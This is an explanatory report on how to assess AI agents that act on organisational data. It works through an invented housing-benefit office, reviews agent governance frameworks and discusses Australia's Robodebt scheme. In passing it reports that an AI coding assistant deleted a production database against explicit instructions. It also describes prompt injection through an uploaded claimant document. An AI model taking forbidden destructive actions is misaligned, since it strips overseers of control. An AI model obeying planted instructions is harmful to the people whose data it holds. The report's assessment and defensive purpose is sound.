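# Assessing AI agents that use data and take actions: engineering and governance criteria

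## What is assessed and by which criteria

An AI agent is software built on a language model that plans and takes several steps towards a goal, using tools. A tool is a function the agent can call to read from or act on another system, such as a database query or a payment. Software agents existed before language models, but they did one narrow job within preset limits, such as ordering stock automatically. AI agents take instructions in ordinary language and work out their own steps. Companies already use them to write code, answer customers and handle IT requests. According to the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, the UK government is exploring them for some public services by 2027. The first experiments concern employment advice, and later ones may cover tasks such as updating someone's address and electoral registration after a move.

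An agent that can read and change an organisation's records needs to be assessed against both engineering and governance criteria. The engineering criteria are reliability, permissions, lineage and auditability. The governance criteria are legitimacy, data minimisation, explainability, recourse and external oversight. Both sets refer to the deployer and to affected people. The deployer is the organisation that puts the agent into use and is accountable for it. An affected person is anyone whose data the agent uses or whose interests its actions affect, even if they never use the agent.

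### The example: a benefits office

This report uses an invented example from here on. A city benefits office has an agent that reviews 10,000 housing-benefit cases a month. The agent reads case files and an income register, updates records, and requests documents from claimants. In about 400 of these cases, it proposes suspending the payment. A caseworker must approve each suspension before it takes effect. This is an approval checkpoint, a point at which the agent must wait for a person's consent before acting. The agent can update records and request documents without approval.

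The office is the deployer. The affected persons are mainly the claimants, but a housing file also holds details of partners, children and landlords. Most of these people will never know that an agent has read their details.

### The parts of an agent and the loop they run in

IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's media and technology regulator, lists eight components of an agent. The model generates text. Instructions, written in natural language, set the agent's role and limits. Memory holds information from earlier steps or sessions. Planning is the model's trained ability to output a series of steps for a task. Tools connect the agent to other systems, and protocols standardise those connections. Controls restrict the agent through access controls on data and tools, automatic checks on its behaviour, and requirements for human approval.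 Logs record what the agent did.

*Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), by the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD), distinguishes working memory, which the agent uses to do its task, from logs, which people use to manage and check the agent. The two are easy to confuse because both store what happened, and both accumulate personal data.

Engineers call the software around the model the harness, or sometimes the scaffold. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, set out the loop in which model and harness work together. For one housing case it would run like this:

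1. The harness assembles a context for the model: the instructions, the goal, descriptions of the available tools, relevant memory and the results so far.
2. The model generates a proposal from that context, for instance a query to the income register for the claimant's earnings since April.
3. The harness checks the proposal against permissions and other rules. It then runs the query, refuses it, or holds it for a person.
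4. The register returns rows or an error message. The harness puts the result into a form the model can use and stores what later steps will need.
5. The model generates its next proposal in the light of the result, and the cycle repeats until the run stops.

In the notation of Zhang and colleagues, the model draws a proposal *y* from a probability distribution that depends on the context *c*, and the executed action *a* is a separate quantity. One call to the model may lead to several actions or to none. The separation matters for an assessor because a written instruction works only at step 2, where it makes some proposals less likely, while an access control works at step 3 and can stop a proposal whatever the model has generated. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which the software company Replit's AI assistant deleted a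 production database despite instructions that forbade it.

### Action-space and autonomy

Two agents with the same components can differ greatly in what they can do, and IMDA describes the difference along two dimensions. One is action-space, the range of actions available to the agent, which is determined by its tools and the permissions on them. It is small if the agent works in a sealed test environment, larger if it can access the organisation's own databases, and larger again if it can access outside services. Write permission widens it more than read permission. An agent that operates a computer through screen and keyboard has the widest action-space because it can do almost anything a person using that computer could.

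Autonomy is how far the agent decides its own steps without a person's approval. It depends on the instructions, which may prescribe a detailed procedure or leave the method open, and on how closely people are involved. IMDA distinguishes four degrees of involvement:

- A person approves every action.
- A person approves significant steps, such as writing to a database or making a payment.
- A person approves only critical steps or steps after a failure, such as deleting a database.
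- A person observes, and perhaps audits the actions afterwards.

An agent's autonomy and its action-space vary independently. A coding agent that searches and reads any file unprompted, but cannot change any, has considerable autonomy and a modest action-space. If the same agent had web and write access but needed approval for every step, it would have a large action-space and little autonomy.

A single label for a whole agent can mislead, as the benefits agent shows. It operates at the second degree of autonomy for suspensions, with a caseworker approving each one, but at the fourth for record updates, even though IMDA lists writing to a database as an example of a step that may call for approval. Describing the agent as "human-approved" would cover 400 actions a month and leave out thousands. The model does not determine the level of autonomy. The AEPD treats it as a design decision of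 the organisation responsible for the data, which must therefore be able to defend it.

### What changes when there is no fixed script

In conventional software, a programmer writes the queries in advance, so a reviewer could read every query the program might send to the income register. According to the ICO, an agent, by contrast, may generate different ways to approach the same problem.

*A Survey of Data Agents* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) places this change on a six-level scale modelled on the one for self-driving cars, from L0, where people do all the work, to L5, where they do none. The most important step here is from L2 to L3. At L2, an agent uses tools and adapts to what they return, within a workflow that people designed. At L3, the agent designs the workflow and people supervise. The benefits agent is near that boundary because the office has fixed the kinds of action it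 can take, but the agent decides which queries to run and whether a document is missing.

One consequence is that privacy can fail in more places. With a chatbot, an organisation could protect data at a single point by filtering the answer. Lahjouji and Colaco (2026) argue in *Agents That Know Too Much* that an agent has no such single point, because sensitive data also passes through the queries it writes, the rows it retrieves, the values it passes to tools and the notes it keeps in memory. A more autonomous agent accesses more data stores, and its user sees less of what happens in them. For example, an agent may write a proper letter asking a claimant for a payslip, but read her partner's medical correspondence while preparing it.

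One successful run is also weak evidence that an agent's next run will succeed. The AEPD notes that a single different token (a word or part of a word), or a delay in another system's reply, can change what an agent does. It attributes this to implementations that leave sources, versions and memory uncontrolled, rather than to anything inherent in agents, though it concedes that control gets harder as systems grow more complex.

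Errors also spread further when an agent works on data. According to *Data Agents* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026), general-purpose agents' mistakes usually stay within a single output, while data agents' mistakes cascade into later analyses. If the benefits agent read a weekly wage as a monthly one and updated the record, next month's review would start from the wrong figure, and so would any other department that uses the file.

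Much of the analysis nonetheless predates agents. The AEPD warns against "technological fog" and gives the example of an agent that books an employee's business trip. An office assistant or a travel agency would use the same data for the same purpose, so all three raise the same questions about purpose, necessity and legal basis. The AEPD recommends starting with those questions and only then adding what is peculiar to agents. That seems right for the benefits office as well, since the question of who may open a housing file existed before software did.

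### Why the deployed system is the thing to assess

Suppliers tend to advertise an agent by naming its underlying model, usually with the model's score on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with automatic or standardised scoring. Such a score is weak evidence about a deployed agent. Zhang and colleagues ran four models in four general-purpose harnesses on matched tasks, four times each, with equal tool permissions and resource limits. On 45 software-repair tasks, the model Kimi K2.7 averaged 10.56 per cent in the harness Codex CLI and 48.89 per cent in OpenCode. On a test of long-context planning, another model, MiniMax M3, averaged 12.67 per cent in Pi CLI and 87.00 per cent in Codex CLI. Codex CLI therefore produced the worst results for one model on one kind of task and the best for another model on a different kind, so a buyer could not have avoided the problem by choosing a single harness.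 The ranking of models also changed with the harness. On the repair tasks, DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview scored higher than MiniMax M3 in Codex CLI, by 36.11 to 30.56 per cent, but lower in OpenCode, by 32.22 to 62.78 per cent.

Other tests also found differences between harnesses, though smaller ones. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a software-engineering benchmark on which Claude Opus 4.5 reached 45.9 per cent in a standardised harness and 55.4 per cent in Claude Code. That gap is 9.5 points, while papers often report differences of two to four points between models as real advances. The size of the effect depends on the task. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) estimated how similarly different harnesses rank the same models, and found strong agreement on one benchmark (0.852) and very little on another (0.151, with an interval from 0.004 to 0.577).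 None of these benchmarks resembles a housing-benefit review, so the office cannot use their figures to estimate the effect in its own case. But the results are a reason to test the assembled agent on the office's own cases, and to test again after changing the harness, the instructions or a tool.

Completion counts can mislead in a similar way. On a benchmark of multi-day workflows, Zhang and colleagues found that Kimi K2.7 in Codex CLI ended all 400 attempts normally but scored 11.96 out of 100. In the DeepAgents harness, the same model ended barely half of its attempts normally but scored 58.65. A dashboard showing that the benefits agent had closed all 10,000 cases would not show how many it had closed correctly.

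The law also applies to the assembled system. One of the ICO's main findings is that an agent's specific design affects how data protection law applies to it. Its examples of poor implementation include agents with no clear purpose and agents connected to databases that their task does not need. Evaluating the model alone would not reveal either fault, because both lie in what the deployer built around it.

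### The nine criteria

| Criterion | Definition | Question for the assessor | Evidence that answers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability (engineering) | Behaving consistently, withstanding small changes, failing predictably and keeping failures mild | Does the agent handle the same case the same way, and how bad are its failures? | Repeated runs; runs with reworded requests and faulty tools; stated confidence compared with results; rule breaches by severity |
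| Permissions (engineering) | Least privilege: giving the agent only the permissions its task requires | What can the agent read and change, and does the task need all of it? | A list of tools and access rights set against the steps of the task; attempts at forbidden actions |
| Lineage (engineering) | The record of where a piece of data came from, how it was changed and what was derived from it | How did this income figure get into this file? | Source, time and each change for every value; links to later uses |
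| Auditability (engineering) | Leaving enough trustworthy evidence for someone to reconstruct an action, check it against a rule and say who was responsible | Can an auditor establish what happened, whether it broke a rule and who answers for it? | Logs with queries, results, retries and approvals, protected against alteration |
| Legitimacy (governance) | The deployer's having the authority and adequate reasons to give this task to an agent | Should an agent have this task at all? | The legal basis; written reasons; the alternatives considered |
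| Data minimisation (governance) | Using only the personal data that is necessary for a stated purpose | Which personal data did the agent use without needing it? | The stated purpose; data used at each step compared with data needed, including memory and logs |
| Explainability (governance) | The ability to give an affected person a true and usable account of how a decision was reached | Can a claimant learn why the office suspended the payment? | Explanations checked against the record of the run; trials with the people who receive them |
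| Recourse (governance) | An affected person's means of contesting a decision and having it reversed or repaired | How does a claimant get a wrong decision put right? | The appeal route; time to correction; payments and records restored |
| External oversight (governance) | Checking by a body that the deployer does not control | Who outside the office can examine the agent, and with what access? | The body's mandate, its rights of access and its findings |

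Several of these criteria are closely related. Reliability is separate from accuracy, the share of tasks an agent gets right. Rabanser and colleagues point out that two agents can have the same accuracy even if one fails on a recognisable type of case and the other fails at random. The office could send cases of the recognisable type to a caseworker, but it has no such remedy for random failures.

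Auditability concerns tracing an action, whereas lineage traces a piece of data. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes auditability, a property of the system, from auditing, the process of reconstructing what happened, and from accountability, the result when an auditor can determine whether the system complied and who was responsible. If a log records every suspension but has no field for the caseworker's approval, nobody can determine from it whether the office followed its own rule.

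An agent can also stay within its permissions but fail at data minimisation, for example by reading a whole case file it is authorised to open when it needs only two fields. Auditability and explainability differ mainly in their audience. A complete log may satisfy an auditor but be useless to a claimant who wants to know which income figure to dispute.

### How the two sets differ

An assessor uses the engineering criteria to check whether the agent does what the deployer authorised it to do, and the governance criteria to check whether the deployer should have authorised it and what affected people can do about the results. An agent that meets one set may not meet the other. Suppose the benefits agent applied the suspension rules without error, stayed within its permissions and logged every step. The assessor would still need to establish whether the city may let software select people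 for suspension, and whether a tenant whose payment had stopped could get a hearing before the rent was due.

The textbook chapter *When is automated decision making legitimate?* opens with cases in which people have complaints that a test of accuracy would miss. A student receives a perfect score for a creative essay and is disappointed to learn that a computer graded it. She objects to the use of a machine for that task. A social media user, locked out by an automated system, insists that he broke no rule, but the platform gives him neither details nor an appeal. He lacks an explanation and recourse whether or not the system judged him correctly.

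*Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) argues that legitimacy should be assessed before fairness, because legitimacy determines whether a system should have power over individuals, while fairness concerns how it uses that power. On this view, discussing fairness first tacitly endorses whoever holds the power. The argument extends to reliability testing, because an office that starts by measuring how accurately its agent selects claimants for suspension has already assumed that an agent should select them.

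## Describing the agent and choosing a framework

An assessment starts with a written description of the agent. Without a list of permissions, nobody can judge whether one of them is excessive, and an assessor who does not know whom the agent's actions reach cannot check whether those people have a way to complain. The description should record:

- each source of data the agent can read, including its own memory and logs
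- each tool, with read access and write access entered separately
- whether the organisation can undo each action, and how quickly
- how much autonomy the agent has for each action
- each outside supplier, with what it can see and change
- every affected person.

In *AGENTSAFE*, Khan, Joyce and Habiba (2025), all at IBM, propose a method for the technical entries. They divide the agent's loop into four phases (plan, act, observe and reflect) and use the code, configuration and documentation to list the tools, interfaces and other resources available in each. They then enter every capability in an Agent Risk Register, with the risk it creates and a scenario in which the harm occurs. In their example, an agent helps doctors with diagnosis. The register pairs the agent's access to patient records with a scenario in which it leaks identifiable details while summarising a case history, and its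 explanations to patients with one in which an oversimplified reason for rejecting a treatment misleads both patient and clinician. The scenarios are the most useful part because an assessor can turn them into tests, which isn't possible with an entry such as "case files: privacy risk".

A supplier's manual describes what the agent is meant to do. If the manual differs from the agent's configuration, the description of the agent should follow the configuration, because that determines what the agent can do.

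The assessor has to go through the data fields and outputs and work out whom each one concerns, because a register built from capabilities will not reveal everyone affected. In the benefits office, landlords appear in the housing files and are also affected when a suspended payment leaves them without rent. Caseworkers belong on the list too, because IMDA recommends measuring how often approvers overrule an agent and how quickly they respond, and an office that does this collects data about its own staff.

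### The description for the benefits office

Suppose that one company supplies the benefits agent and maintains its harness, a second company runs the model, and a national agency runs the income register. The entries for the tools would look like this:

| Tool | Data involved | Access | Can the office undo the action? | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case-file search | Housing files, including family details and some medical letters | Read | No: it can delete the agent's notes but cannot reverse a disclosure | None |
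| Income-register query | Claimants' earnings | Read | No, for the same reason | None |
| Record update | Income, address and household fields | Write | Yes, if the old value survives and nobody has used the new one | None |
| Document request | A letter to the claimant | Write, outside the office | No: it can only send a correction | None |
| Suspension proposal | A case summary and a reason | Write, to a caseworker's queue | Yes before approval; afterwards it can restore the payment but not always repair the consequences | Caseworker, every time |

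The column on undoing actions is the hardest to fill in. IMDA contrasts an agent that schedules meetings, which can easily be rescheduled, with one that emails people outside the organisation. It adds that a change becomes hard to reverse once it triggers further obligations, such as a contract. Housing benefit is similar. If a payment is restored before the rent is due, the tenant may not be harmed, but if it is restored a month later, the landlord may already have begun eviction. A date is therefore more useful in this column than a yes or no.

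The supplier entries need the same care. The company that maintains the harness can change the agent's instructions. The company that runs the model receives whatever the harness puts into the context, which may include extracts from housing files. The national agency learns which people the office is looking up. IMDA advises deployers to ask suppliers how they handle data and whether they log tool calls, and to narrow the agent's task or its access to sensitive data if the answers are inadequate. The drug company MSD, one of IMDA's case studies, goes further. By default, it confines agents built into suppliers' software to that software, because suppliers may not have tested actions that cross platforms.

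### How the description sets the depth of the assessment

IMDA treats risk as a function of impact and likelihood, and lists factors that affect each. An assessor can find most of these factors in the agent's description.

| Factor | Affects | Benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerance of error in the field | Impact | Low tolerance: a wrong suspension can leave rent unpaid |
| Access to sensitive data | Impact | Extensive, and riskier if memory persists between cases |
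| Access to external systems | Impact and likelihood | An outside register, letters to claimants and documents from them |
| Scope of actions | Impact | Five fixed tools, three of which write |
| Reversibility | Impact | Mixed, as the inventory shows |
| Autonomy | Likelihood | Moderate: the agent chooses its queries but not its kinds of action |
| Task complexity | Likelihood | High: several steps per case, some needing judgement |
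| Provision by an outside party | Likelihood | Two companies, each only partly visible to the office |
| System complexity | Likelihood | Low: a single agent |

External systems appear under both headings because data can leave and attacks can enter through them. In prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in content that the agent will read. Claimants' documents come from outside the office, so an uploaded payslip could contain such instructions even though the agent never browses the web.

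IMDA gives no weights or thresholds for its factors and presents the list as incomplete. The factors include the number of business processes that depend on the agent, but not the number of people its decisions affect or how well those people can cope with a mistake. Both matter a good deal for a public body, so the benefits office should add them.

Two of IMDA's case studies show how organisations have turned such factors into tiers. Dayos, a Singapore automation company, scored each type of internal IT request on the severity of a mistake, the reversibility of the action and the feasibility of human review. Its agent handles about 60 per cent of requests alone, including password resets, and a reviewer audits a sample biweekly. Another 30 per cent need an engineer's approval. The agent does not handle the last 10 per cent, such as security changes. MSD classifies the agent itself, using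 five levels of agency based on factors such as permissions, human oversight and the data in scope. Agents at low levels get a quick review, those at middle levels get an impact assessment, and those at higher levels get an architecture review, with testing where appropriate.

IMDA reports no error rates for either scheme, so the cases show only that organisations can run tiers of this kind. Dayos's sorting is questionable because it puts access requests in the lowest tier as fully reversible. If the agent gave someone access by mistake, revoking it would not undo what that person had already read. The same objection applies to an office that treats read-only tools as harmless.

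The benefits agent's autonomy varies by action, so assigning a tier to each action suits it better than giving the whole agent a single level. A scheme based on agency would tend to rate suspension proposals as low risk because a person approves each one, even though these proposals can do the most damage. If the agent updated one record in each of the 10,000 cases and got one update in a hundred wrong, it would leave 100 wrong records a month that nobody had checked. The same error rate among the 400 suspension proposals would produce four wrong ones. A caseworker might catch some of them, but each one that got through could cost a household its rent money.

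Record updates and suspensions both need a deep assessment, but for different reasons. With record updates, the assessor should concentrate on reliability and lineage, because there are many errors and they spread. With suspensions, explanations and appeals matter as much as the error rate. Document requests can have a lighter check, unless the office suspends people who fail to reply. In that case, the assessor should treat a mistaken letter as the first step of a suspension.

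A description also goes out of date. IMDA recommends that organisations decide in advance which events will trigger a new review, including model updates, changed tools, worse performance and new legal requirements. A reworded prompt may need only a light review, while a new model or a change in autonomy may need a full one. IMDA suggests an immediate new risk assessment for changes that affect high-stakes decisions. The benefits office would have to review its description again if it let the agent suspend payments below a certain amount without approval, even if the software stayed the same.

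### What kinds of framework exist

After describing the agent, the assessor can look for a framework that fits the description. None of the published frameworks for agents is itself law, and they differ in how finished they are, who they are for and how they are organised.

Singapore's framework comes closest to a general manual. It is meant for any organisation that deploys agents, whether built in-house or bought. Compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, as Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* explains. The framework has four parts, which roughly follow the life of a deployment: assessing and limiting risks, making people accountable, applying technical controls, and preparing the people who use the agent. Each part includes case studies from companies and public bodies.

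MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a statement from the country's digital ministry, announced the framework's first version on 22 January 2026. Version 1.5, released in May and updated on 5 June, draws on feedback from more than 60 companies and adds risk factors for complex systems and outside suppliers. AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026) describes a supplementary testing guide that IMDA released in October, with four steps: identify risks, design tests, analyse results and logs, then keep monitoring and retesting. The guide covers both an agent's result and how the agent reached it. According to Chee's *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* (2026), the latter includes the tools the agent used, the information it accessed and whether it kept to its permissions. An assessor using version 1.5 should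 also read the guide, and should check for a newer version of the framework because CNA's *Singapore government running trials to understand how to implement AI agents responsibly* (2026) reports that the government is reviewing its frameworks.

The AEPD addresses a narrower group, the organisations responsible for processing personal data and those that process it for them. Its guidelines, at version 1.1 since February 2026, introduce the issues that agents raise under data protection law. They describe the technology, then cover vulnerabilities, compliance issues, threats and measures, in that order. They exclude household use, the development of language models, and agents that process no personal data. They also do not set out to judge whether any particular use complies, so an office that followed every measure would still have to show that its own use of housing files was lawful.

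The January 2026 *Tech futures* report from the ICO, the UK regulator, presents its views on data protection as "early thoughts" and is not guidance. It lists eight risks, including overly broad purposes, unclear responsibilities along the supply chain, and a growing volume of automated decisions, and outlines four scenarios for how organisations might adopt agents over the next two to five years. The ICO planned to consult in 2026 on updated guidance about automated decision-making. A British assessor can use the report to see what concerns the regulator but cannot cite it as a standard that an agent has met.

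NIST, the US standards institute, has no single framework for agents but has published separate documents, mostly about security. In February 2026, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) asked for comments on a possible project about how agents identify themselves and obtain permissions. A later blog post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), continues that work. NIST's more recent documents often use "super intelligence" (SI) where earlier ones used AI. One example is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026), written with two US security agencies. Its ten voluntary practices, arranged in five stages from preparation to reporting, are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable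 agents, though they may also apply to deployers. In November, NIST (2026) issued a draft classification of attacks on agentic systems, open for comment until 18 December.

NIST is also updating its general framework for AI risk. On 9 December, NIST (2026) released a draft SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, the successor to its AI Risk Management Framework 1.0. Organisations that built their procedures on version 1.0 should expect to revise them.

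Khan and colleagues offer the most complete design among academic proposals. Its nine components range from the risk register through permissions, testing, live monitoring and emergency stops to recovery and improvement. They argue that existing frameworks have a "static guardrail problem", because an organisation certifies a system once and then assumes that it will keep behaving well. That was a fair criticism of general AI frameworks in December 2025, but it applies less to Singapore's, which appeared a month later and recommends continuous testing and monitoring. Khan and colleagues plan to run 50 to 100 test scenarios but report no results, so they have not yet shown that their own design works.

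In *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents*, Cheng, Cheng and Siu (2026) base their proposal on transparency, accountability and trustworthiness, and increase an agent's autonomy in stages as it proves reliable. They illustrate it with an agent that answers customers' emails, which they say is neither a production deployment nor an empirical evaluation. Both proposals can give an assessor ideas and templates, but neither provides evidence that an organisation using it will have fewer failures.

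### How far the frameworks cover the nine criteria

In the table below, "full" means that a framework gives the criterion its own heading or specific measures that address its main elements. "Partial" means that it covers one aspect of the criterion, or only mentions or illustrates it. The marks show coverage, not the quality of the advice. The AEPD marks are based on the headings in its table of contents, and the ICO marks on its executive summary. The NIST column covers the documents on agent identity, incidents and attacks, but not the general risk framework.

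| Criterion | IMDA | AEPD | ICO | NIST | Khan and colleagues | Cheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Full | Full | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Permissions | Full | Full | Partial | Partial | Full | Partial |
| Lineage | Partial | Partial | None | None | Partial | Partial |
| Auditability | Full | Full | Partial | Partial | Full | Full |
| Legitimacy | Partial | Partial | Partial | None | None | None |
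| Data minimisation | Partial | Full | Partial | None | Partial | None |
| Explainability | Partial | Full | Partial | None | Partial | Partial |
| Recourse | Partial | Partial | Partial | None | None | None |
| External oversight | Partial | None | Partial | Partial | Partial | None |

Some of these marks are borderline. On legitimacy, IMDA advises organisations to weigh risks against benefits and notes that fixed workflows serve some tasks better than agents do, but it does not cover whether the deployer has the authority to give an agent the task. The AEPD has a heading on lawful processing, but a lawful basis for using the data is only part of what a city needs before it lets software select tenants for suspension.

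IMDA gets a partial mark for recourse because it advises giving users a human contact they can approach if they are dissatisfied with a decision. The advice does not cover reversing the decision or repairing its effects. It also covers only users, meaning people who interact with the agent or use it in their work, which excludes the landlord and the claimant's partner. The AEPD has headings on reversing an agent's actions and on people's data protection rights, which apply whether or not someone uses the agent. Its mark is also partial, because correcting a figure in a file does not by itself restore a payment.

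No framework gets a full mark for lineage. IMDA recommends taint tracing, which maps how untrusted data moves through a system, but as a way to find attacks. Khan and colleagues propose a graph that links prompts, plans, tool calls and outcomes. This graph would help the office reconstruct a suspension and could show which records the agent had read, but it would not necessarily show that a wrong income figure had passed from the housing file into another department's calculations.

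The documents also provide little guidance on external oversight. In one of IMDA's case studies, a consultancy tests whether a property company's agent reveals data to employees who lack access to it, but the framework does not recommend outside testing for agents generally. The joint practices of NIST, NSA and CISA include notifying the government and informing the public, but only about incidents. Khan and colleagues suggest that their metrics could support independent audits but do not specify who would conduct them.

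The same word can mean different things in different frameworks, so it is easy to overestimate what a framework covers. Cheng and colleagues use "transparency" to mean records of the agent's states, actions and approvals, which falls under auditability in the nine criteria. For IMDA, transparency includes telling users that they are dealing with an agent and what it may do. An office could therefore tick "transparency" because it keeps good logs, even if it has told claimants nothing. Assessors should compare frameworks by what each requires people to do.

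### When to combine two frameworks

One framework can be enough for an agent with limited reach. If an agent only diagnoses faults in test software and handles no personal data, the AEPD's guidelines do not apply, and Singapore's framework covers most of what an assessor needs. A second framework is worth adding when the agent's description includes something the first covers poorly, usually personal data, exposure to attack or sector-specific rules.

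The benefits agent needs a second framework because it uses personal data. Singapore's IMDA framework can organise the assessment, since it starts from a deployer's decisions and covers testing and permissions in detail. The AEPD's guidelines add full coverage of data minimisation and explainability. They also consider risks to the people whose data the agent uses, which corrects a weakness in the IMDA framework, where the organisation decides whether the remaining risk is tolerable. Claimants bear much of that risk, so the benefits office should not be the only judge of how much they can tolerate. Outside the EU, the assessor would replace the legal provisions in the AEPD's guidelines with local ones but could still use the list of measures.

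Assessing agents that read web pages or messages from strangers also requires a security document, and NIST's classification of attacks is a reasonable choice once it is final. Sector rules may apply too. Xinhua's *Singapore unveils safeguards framework for AI agents in finance* (2026) reports on a white paper by the country's financial regulator and the industry. The white paper proposes verifying and recording each action before an agent carries it out, and financial firms have tested this approach in payments, wealth management and other areas. A bank in Singapore would probably want to use the white paper alongside the general framework.

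Combining frameworks also exposes conflicts between them. IMDA wants organisations to keep records of an agent's failures that nobody can delete. The AEPD lists excessive retention as a threat and recommends strict retention periods. Both positions are sensible, but they conflict if a failed run of the benefits agent contains a child's medical letter. Keeping the whole run for ever would follow IMDA's recommendation but not the AEPD's. The office could instead keep a protected record of what the agent did, with references to the files in place of their contents, and set a date for deleting the rest. Where no such compromise is possible, a duty under data protection law takes precedence over a voluntary framework.

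Even together, the Singaporean and Spanish documents only partly cover lineage, legitimacy, recourse and external oversight. For those criteria, the benefits office has to consult the law on housing benefit, its own appeals procedure and the bodies that already audit the city. A framework written for every kind of deployer is unlikely to describe these.

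## Deciding whether the agent should have the task

An assessor should check legitimacy before running any tests, because a bad answer can make the tests pointless. The check mostly means reading statutes, agreements and minutes of decisions, so it costs little compared with weeks of testing. Testing first also creates pressure to carry on: a city that has paid for impressive results will not welcome the news that it had no power to use the agent. There are five questions to ask, in this order:

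1. What legal power does the deployer have for the task, and what is its lawful basis for using the data?
2. What purpose has it stated, and has anyone else who controls the data agreed?
3. Who adopted the rule that the agent applies?
4. Did affected people have a say?
5. Would a less intrusive method do?

The agent must pass the first three questions, however well it does on the others. Poor consultation is usually a reason to do more work rather than cancel the project. If a less intrusive method would work, the assessor may have to start again, because in EU law every lawful basis except consent covers only necessary uses of data.

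### Legal power, lawful basis and purpose

A public body needs a legal power to take a decision and a lawful basis for using personal data to take it. A city's power to suspend a payment comes from a statute or regulation, which may set conditions. The lawful basis comes from data protection law, and Article 6 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lists six: consent, a contract, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a public task and legitimate interests. Public authorities cannot use legitimate interests for their official tasks. Consent is also a poor fit, because a tenant who would lose her rent money by refusing cannot agree freely. That leaves the benefits office with a public task or a legal obligation, and either must rest on EU or national law. To use the medical letters in its files, the office also needs a justification under Article 9, which protects health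 data.

Permission to use data and permission to act on it are separate. A city may hold every income figure lawfully and still have no power to stop a payment before hearing from the tenant. If the statute lets "an officer" suspend a payment when satisfied that the claimant's circumstances have changed, a caseworker must make that judgment. An agent can prepare the decision, but a caseworker who approves its proposals without reading them has left the decision to the agent.

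The GDPR's purpose limitation principle also requires organisations to collect data for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes, and not to use it later in ways incompatible with them. This is harder to respect with an agent than with a fixed program because the agent writes its own queries, and a vague purpose such as "improving benefit administration" would permit nearly all of them. An auditor could judge whether a query falls within a more specific purpose, such as "checking whether a change in income since the last review affects entitlement". If the office later wanted the agent to search the same files for illegal subletting, it would have to treat that as a new purpose and consider, among other things, how closely it relates to the old one and how it could affect the tenants.

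### Robodebt: a scheme without legal authority

Australia's Robodebt scheme demanded repayment of welfare benefits from people who had often been entitled to them. Its software, which was not an AI agent, matched the welfare agency's records with annual income figures from the tax office, then applied a fixed formula. When the agency had no better evidence, it divided a person's annual income evenly across the year's fortnights and treated the result as their actual earnings in each one.

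The law, however, tied entitlement to what people actually earned in each fortnight. In an invented example, a student claims benefit for half a year while earning nothing, then works for the other half and earns $13,000. The formula would spread her income over 26 fortnights, at $500 each. It would therefore assign her $6,500 of undeclared earnings over the 13 fortnights when she had no job, and the agency would ask for money back.

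A Royal Commission reported on the scheme in July 2023. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reproduces the preface, in which the commissioner, Catherine Holmes, calls income averaging without other evidence "patently unreliable" and remarks on how little interest officials showed in whether the scheme was legal. Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude* reports that $1.73 billion in unlawful debts was raised against more than 400,000 people between July 2015 and November 2019. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, from a later government, counts more than 500,000 victims.

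*Crude, cruel and unlawful*, an article in the Australian law journal LSJ, uses the commission's findings to trace the most important warning, which came before the launch. In June 2014, the Department of Human Services (DHS) set out the scheme in a minute that did not identify legislation as an obstacle. The Department of Social Services heard about the idea in October and sought its own legal advice, and in November its lawyers replied that averaging "did not accord with legislation". The commission found no evidence that anyone passed this advice to DHS at the time, and the scheme began eight months later.

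More warnings followed. According to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, tribunal members rejected income averaging in numerous individual cases and several oversight agencies held inquiries, but the scheme continued until 2019. It ended only after the Federal Court found it unlawful. Holmes also describes dishonesty and collusion to conceal the scheme's lack of legal foundation. An assessor should therefore ask every department involved, in writing, whether it holds legal advice on the scheme, including advice that nobody acted on.

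Robodebt's debts were often wrong as well as unlawful, so a good accuracy test might also have stopped the scheme. This makes it an imperfect example of legitimacy and accuracy being separate matters, though it is sometimes cited as proof of that. The software would have passed a test against its specification, because it correctly divided annual income by 26. It would have failed a test against people's real fortnightly earnings, but only a tester who had read the law would have known to use those. Settling the legal question first therefore has a practical benefit, because it determines what counts as a correct answer.

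The benefits agent could repeat Robodebt's averaging mistake without anyone choosing it. If the income register returned only an annual figure for one claimant, the model might divide it by twelve. A lawyer could object to Robodebt's averaging because it was a written policy, but an agent's improvised averaging might appear in a few dozen files without being written in any policy.

### When someone else controls the data

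A deployer may also need permission from the organisation that runs the system its agent enters. In November 2025, for example, Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over the assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser, which can shop on Amazon for its user. Amazon complained that the assistant did not identify itself and that Perplexity would not withdraw it. In March 2026, a federal judge barred the assistant from Amazon. She found strong evidence that it entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon", as MediaPost's *Judge Bans Perplexity Shopping Agent From Amazon* reported. An appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, suspended the ban before it took effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

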